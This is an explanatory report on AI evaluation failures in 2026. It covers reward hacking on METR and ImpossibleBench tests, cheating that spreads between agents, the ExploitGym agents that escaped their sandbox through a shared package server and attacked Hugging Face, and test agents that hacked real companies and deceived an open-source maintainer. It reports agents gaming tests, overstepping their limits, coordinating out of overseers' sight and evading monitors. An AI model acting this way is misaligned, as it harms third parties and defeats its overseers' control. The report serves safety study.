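Cheating made it almost impossible for METR to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR calculates it by comparing how reliably the model completes software tasks with how long those tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half the tasks that take a person two hours. The measure doesn't describe how long the model itself works, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

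METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the runs with cheating.

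| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

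The highest estimate is also an extrapolation. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a model appears to succeed at nearly all of them, there is little evidence from which to calculate the limit of its ability.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust, so a company deciding how to release a model could not rely on the independent test alone. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

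### Tasks that only cheating can pass

In most evaluations, somebody has to decide whether a successful run was honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of this work in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so that no correct solution should pass. In the sorting contest, for example, the instructions might ask for alphabetical order while one test expects Berlin before Amsterdam. Following the instructions means failing the tests, so a model's pass rate serves as its cheating rate.

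The researchers adapted 103 small problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 larger tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each, they made one version with a single altered answer and another with two tests that contradicted each other. The models could read and edit the tests, though the instructions told them not to change them. They could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the small problems with an altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI's later results don't show the same pattern. These rates can't be compared with CAISI's, which come from ordinary benchmarks, where an agent can usually succeed by doing the work.

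Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but made the models worse at the original tasks. Letting models read the tests without editing them restored most of that performance, but it didn't stop them from writing code that recognized the tests and returned the expected results. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

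A pass doesn't always prove that the model cheated. A few solutions passed even when the model couldn't see the tests, apparently because it had tried to handle unexpected cases. In another task, Claude Opus 4.1 kept prioritizing an outdated setting and said this was for backward compatibility. An AI monitor accepted the explanation, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

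The same monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on small problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Evaluators who rely on such monitors could therefore be missing a lot of cheating in long, complicated runs, though newer monitors may do better.

### What instructions change, and whether models mean to cheat

METR and Zhong's team got very different results when they tried to prevent cheating with instructions. METR tested four instructions on one research task, running o3 20 times with each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the instruction presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

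Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the small problems with contradictory tests by giving it stricter instructions. The loosest instructions were to pass all the tests and not modify them. The strictest were to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape the code around the tests. The wording made no significant difference to performance on the original problems.

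Part of the improvement probably came from telling the model what counted as a violation, and part from giving it an acceptable way to fail. A separate experiment supports the second explanation. When models could end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

Even with strict wording, however, o3 cheated on 33% of the small problems, and GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks fell only from 66% to 54%. Evaluators should write clear rules, but they can't assume that models will follow them.

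It is harder to establish whether the models intend to cheat. AISI's label doesn't imply deceptive intent. NIST explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for a test's validity, and that a model's willingness to go against what its users want is a separate problem.

Some models can recognize that they are breaking the rules. After o3 planned to take the scorer's answer in the graphics task, METR asked it whether this fit the user's intention, and o3 answered no ten times out of ten. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. On other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. AISI also thinks some of the models' defenses of their actions could reflect genuine misunderstandings.

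METR suspects that models learn this behavior in training, where they earn rewards for high scores. It even counted some runs as reward hacking when o3 tried to read answers that didn't exist, wrongly assuming that the task supplied them. These attempts couldn't raise o3's score, but METR thought they might be a habit left over from training.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most evaluations test one agent at a time, but developers increasingly let agents work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how a teammate's cheating affects other agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

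The agents worked on small ImpossibleBench problems. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't.

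In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

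Two other OpenAI models cheated less often but reacted in the same way. When the models saw one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

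Vaid considers two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference. A cheat may also simply show agents how to pass a test that correct code always fails, which would explain why many of them copied rejected cheats.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When the file had no labels, a chat message about the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a similar experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the file had already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

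Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The cheating didn't always continue. When the networks started a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, versus 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%.

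These experiments probably exaggerate how often cheating would spread in ordinary work. Every problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But cheating also spread in a Google DeepMind experiment in which an agent found the exploit itself. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. About an hour after the start, when they had correctly solved 37, one agent found an exploit in the scorer. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

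### Does a lower rate mean a better model?

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better on a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face intrusion to measure whether models stay within their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public products, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

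This is encouraging and suggests that training can reduce cheating far more than adding a sentence to the instructions. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

The model also often recognized that it was taking a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehavior gave little evidence about the model's alignment either way, Transformer reports. METR had raised a related concern in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was partly reassured by Sol's open cheating, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior, but warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

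## The ExploitGym evaluation and the intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a security test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but hundreds of them spent several days attacking Hugging Face to try to improve their scores. The attack didn't improve their scores, because they were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test.

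### What ExploitGym tests

Turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack is difficult. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents can do it. Each of its 898 tasks is built from a real flaw in widely used software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to build an attack that runs unauthorized code on a separate target, and prove that the attack worked by retrieving a flag it can't reach any other way.

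In the published design, a captured flag counts only if the agent used the flaw it was given. Real software often has more than one flaw, so an AI judge reads the record of the run to decide which one the agent used. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. The judging seems reliable, since one AI judge agreed with human reviewers on all 58 sample runs and the other agreed on 56. Wang and colleagues consider the rejected flags a sign of real skill, but a defender can't judge how serious one flaw is from an attack on another.

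The team did not have a working attack for every task, and warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit.

### Why OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards

AI companies put filters on their public models to block hacking requests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on ExploitGym, and in 88% of runs the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Testing with the filters on therefore measures the filters rather than the model's hacking ability. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it left the filters off to find out what its models could do without them, so that it could choose suitable safeguards before a release. It had also made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

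That is a good reason to remove a filter, but OpenAI also left out protections that block nothing. It already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning during much of their training and most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the ExploitGym evaluations. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change what an agent can do, so OpenAI could probably have used one without distorting the measurement.

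The sandbox therefore had to provide most of the protection. It had no direct internet connection, but agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package server. The server ran OpenAI's own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which downloads software packages and stores them for reuse. It could connect to the internet, and many sandboxes used the same credentials for it, so it gave the agents a possible way out and a shared place to leave things for one another.

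### Two months of warnings

Agents began misusing the package server during training, when they were given tasks they couldn't complete. On May 8, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the server, but left a file there. (The report's table of events dates the first such file to April 20.) On May 12, another agent left a note on the server asking if anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the shared credentials allowed them to write files.

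By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI says the people who led the response to the next incident, in July, did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

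It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server late on July 4. While restoring service on July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that somebody had taken control. They shut the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. OpenAI restarted its security evaluations on July 7.

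These repairs addressed the flaw the responders had found, but the sandboxes still shared a server that could connect to the internet. Agents were online again a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8.

### The intrusion

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. On July 8 one of them concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that others were using the same package server, and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

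On July 9 agents took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, to run a related benchmark, CyberGym. They later used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform remained secure. On July 10 an agent found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems began on July 11, when agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. They ran code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They moved from the first server to several connected systems in less than 13 hours. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12,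 and nobody has explained why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff had detected the attack and were reconstructing it with the help of open-source AI models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI discovered its role because of a separate attack. Agents had returned to attacking its internal systems, and on July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems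 alone after July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, which led Anthropic to review its own security tests.

### The message board

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

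About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The agents soon divided up the work. One of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted these often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer for experiments likely to break their own test. But agents also duplicated work, got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause.

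More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the results would help everyone on the board, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

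Experiments have since shown cheating spreading between agents in a similar way, but training probably also prepared these agents for it. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that training had rewarded the research model for this kind of behavior. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a flaw that gave it access, copied the original and earned a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also trained the model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so it is less surprising that its agents rebuilt one within about a day of the restart.

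### Tasks that nobody could solve

The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't solve its task may look around for days if its budget allows, which an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to do. OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy, and it found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the board.

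A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above OpenAI's 198. The numbers may differ because OpenAI counted a task as solved if any model had found the flag, even through a different flaw.

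The same thing had happened in May, when the first notes came from agents that lacked a file they needed. It had also happened in the earlier cases at OpenAI and AISI, where a configuration mistake blocked a task and the model looked for another way to succeed. Evaluators can't always avoid impossible tasks, because proving that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than finding an attack, but they can give agents an acceptable way to stop. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could ask for human help.

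### The check that OpenAI left out

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could compute the correct one for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their computed flags and received full marks.

The agents held back because they expected a second check by an AI judge, which they had read about in the ExploitGym paper. Their instructions also said that using anything other than the specified flaw would count as a failure. Some thought they would be disqualified just for seeing a computed flag, and warned newcomers not to look at theirs. But OpenAI had never added the judge to its version of the test. The attack on Hugging Face therefore gained the agents nothing, and many of them had held the correct flag for days.

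Much of the work on the message board went into making a computed flag look earned. Some agents also experimented with falsifying records of their actions, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than human reviewers.

The missing judge would have been a problem even without the intrusion. Nearly half of the flags that GPT-5.5 captured in the tests by Wang and colleagues did not come from the specified flaw, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted all of them. An agent that computed the flag would have looked like an expert attacker, so OpenAI could have badly overestimated its models' abilities. Adding the judge would have improved the measurement, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents would have been right about the scorer and had just as much reason to look for a way around it.

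### Answers or information about the scorer?

OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that all the evidence suggested the models were focused on finding a solution to ExploitGym, and that they had looked for one in Hugging Face's production database. A month later, it still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver", but added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they had read about the scorer.

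Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Many agents were already confident that their own tasks were impossible, which would mean there were no solutions to steal. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also run the ExploitGym targets, in which case agents could replace them with easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when the other agents found no connection.

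The researchers' explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents could compute flags more than a day before they found working Hugging Face credentials. But some of what the agents took fits OpenAI's explanation. They downloaded a large private file from CyberGym, whose tasks overlap with ExploitGym's, and it could have contained solutions as well as clues about scoring. Both motives were probably present, since hundreds of agents were working on different tasks.

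The answer affects what an evaluator should do. Keeping solutions off the internet protects against agents that try to copy them, but it does little against agents that have stopped trying to solve the task and try to fool the scorer instead. For those agents, any system that might hold information about the test becomes a target.

### What the investigations left out

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records they saw dated from July 7 or later. They did not examine how training had produced the behavior, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what happened inside OpenAI's network after July 13. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers say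 it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text.

The researchers had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could read only a small part themselves. So they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was assessing. They saw no sign that it lied to them but aren't sure they would have noticed. The main figures are less likely to be affected, because the researchers also had a copy of the message board. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of what agents did on it.

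They also say that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and more of the security details, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check its main findings, but it is still a company's account of its own failure. It concentrates on technical lessons and leaves how staff handled the early warnings to a separate review. Neither report explains why, on June 27, people who had seen agents using the package server as a route into the network let the run continue.

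### Critics and the case for an ordinary failure

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it showed what AI models can now do. Some people found this too flattering. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, calling the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also said the law is unclear, because a hacking offense normally requires knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

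Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI to share more information in the first days, when its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses. It also mentions alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

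Critics who see the incident as an ordinary failure of network security and incident response can find most of their evidence in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI gave many untrusted programs the same credentials for one server and let that server connect to the internet. One team saw the misuse in May, but in July the people who needed to know about it did not. Staff let a run continue after a serious alert. When the server crashed, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests two days later with the same basic layout. A security engineer would have objected to most of this long before AI agents existed. The organizers of DARPA's 2016 contest expected contestants to attack the contest itself, and physically separated the competing machines from the outside world.

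In OpenAI's defense, the agents found several flaws that neither it nor JFrog had known about, and the number and speed of the agents made the attack harder to handle than most. But unknown flaws are a normal part of security work, which is why engineers use several independent barriers. OpenAI agrees in its report that basic measures such as isolation and limited permissions remain vital and that nobody should rely fully on any single one. The agents' abilities explain how they got through the first barrier, but the lack of a good second one and the decision to let the run continue were ordinary mistakes.

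### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model in July and locked away its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company's other changes correspond fairly closely to the assumptions that had failed.

| What OpenAI had relied on | How it failed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes have no direct internet access | A shared server could connect on an agent's behalf | Removed the server and began adding two independent layers of network controls |
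| Agents with separate tasks work alone | They could leave messages on the same server | Is training models to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| Agents keep to the task even when they are stuck | Many turned to riskier methods | Is expanding rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Monitoring covers the dangerous work | Nothing read the agents' reasoning during these tests | Requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests |
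| Staff stop a dangerous run | They let one continue after an alert | Expects staff to pause activity after a severe alert unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes |

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. The company also received an alert two weeks before the breach and didn't act on it. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the better monitors.

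OpenAI also reports that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. This protection would be easy to add, and the result suggests that the bare research setup contributed to the problem. But these were early experiments, and even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company launches tens of thousands of agents.

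### The pauses and the November rules

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the company's first pause over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. It had also concluded that Astra, its next model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. Astra had not taken part in the intrusion.

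The new protections failed on September 20, when another internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

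During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this a long-term goal and admits that AI models are currently too unpredictable for the same rigor.

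OpenAI then rebuilt its training environment to work offline and had its strongest models attack it. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI is better off finding such weaknesses itself, but a stronger model may find others, so OpenAI will have to keep repeating the exercise.

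OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets rules for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and then monitors it closely. A public release requires further protections against large-scale misuse and misbehavior. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) adds in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that models now train without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

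On July 19, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. A 35-second switch would have helped once somebody decided to use it, but would have made no difference on June 27, when staff saw no need to stop. The automatic stop doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but it works only if the monitoring detects the connection. In July, the agents' connections came from a package server that OpenAI had allowed to go online.

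## Security tests in which agents reached real organizations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for agents that had reached the internet, and found some. AISI detected a separate case a week later, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have since confirmed others. Somebody had left these agents' internet connection open by mistake or had opened it on purpose, so they didn't need an unknown flaw to get online. They were mostly looking for a flag rather than trying to fool a scorer, and they attacked outside systems that they usually described as part of the exercise.

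### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of these runs, all in CTF challenges from Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also left out the filters that block hacking in its public products, as is usual in tests of hacking skill.

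In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its fictional target and then found a real company with almost the same name. It took credentials and user records from the company, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Each time, the model recognized that the company was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026.

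The third model was an internal research model. After 24 hours, the test environment shut down the machine it was targeting. The model then searched for other targets and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from September 9, adds a fourth incident that the search had missed, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It then entered a third party's system and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

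Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious. It has given METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests gave no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### One test company, four developers

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 about a similar problem with one of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), the model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then used credentials it had found to operate the site. As in the earlier case, the model acted on the assumption that it was offline. The break-in required only a basic security flaw.

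Meta's and Google's cases are known mainly from press reports, which Willison quotes. A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. Google had known since July but hadn't considered the cases worth disclosing, because Gemini did no harm and ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real.

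Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known website that used it. This explains the OpenAI case and the attacks by Opus 4.7, but not the PyPI package or the research model's search for a new target, which Anthropic says occurred in different scenarios. All of Anthropic's cases involved the open connection.

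In a statement reported in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular emphasized that there had been no sandbox escape. That is accurate but not very reassuring, because it means the models had no barrier to get past. Irregular also argues that the name-matching incident reveals little about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. This is a fair point about the models' abilities, but it doesn't address whether a model should have attacked the site at all. The models did not all behave alike once they had evidence that a target was real.

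The cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent check, but when they all hire the same one, a single mistake can affect all of them. CTF organizers who share a contest platform run the same risk.

### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters for the same reason. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized.

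Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. The two models had similar numbers of runs, 43 and 35, but most of the actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so the counts are a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the task. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the denial. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, according to the technical report that Willison summarizes.

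The agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left in public. AISI had isolated the agents from its own infrastructure, but they could still help one another over an open internet connection, much as agents at OpenAI could through the shared package server.

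AISI discovered the activity on the morning of July 28, when its ordinary security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring to follow the agents' actions during the test. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

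The scope in the agents' instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what they could do on the internet. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

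Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined unrestricted internet access with disabled filters. AISI says this combination was common practice. It also says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also building finer network controls into its simulated networks, adding live monitoring, checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and auditing past tests for similar behavior.

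### A faulty test or a misaligned model?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were offline, and simulated networks often contain realistic details, so a real company could easily look like part of the exercise. The models did not have to break out of anything, and they kept working on their assigned task, though the newest one stopped by itself.

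This account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now found two forms of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning (the models tended to explain away evidence that would have required them to stop) and recklessness (they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task).

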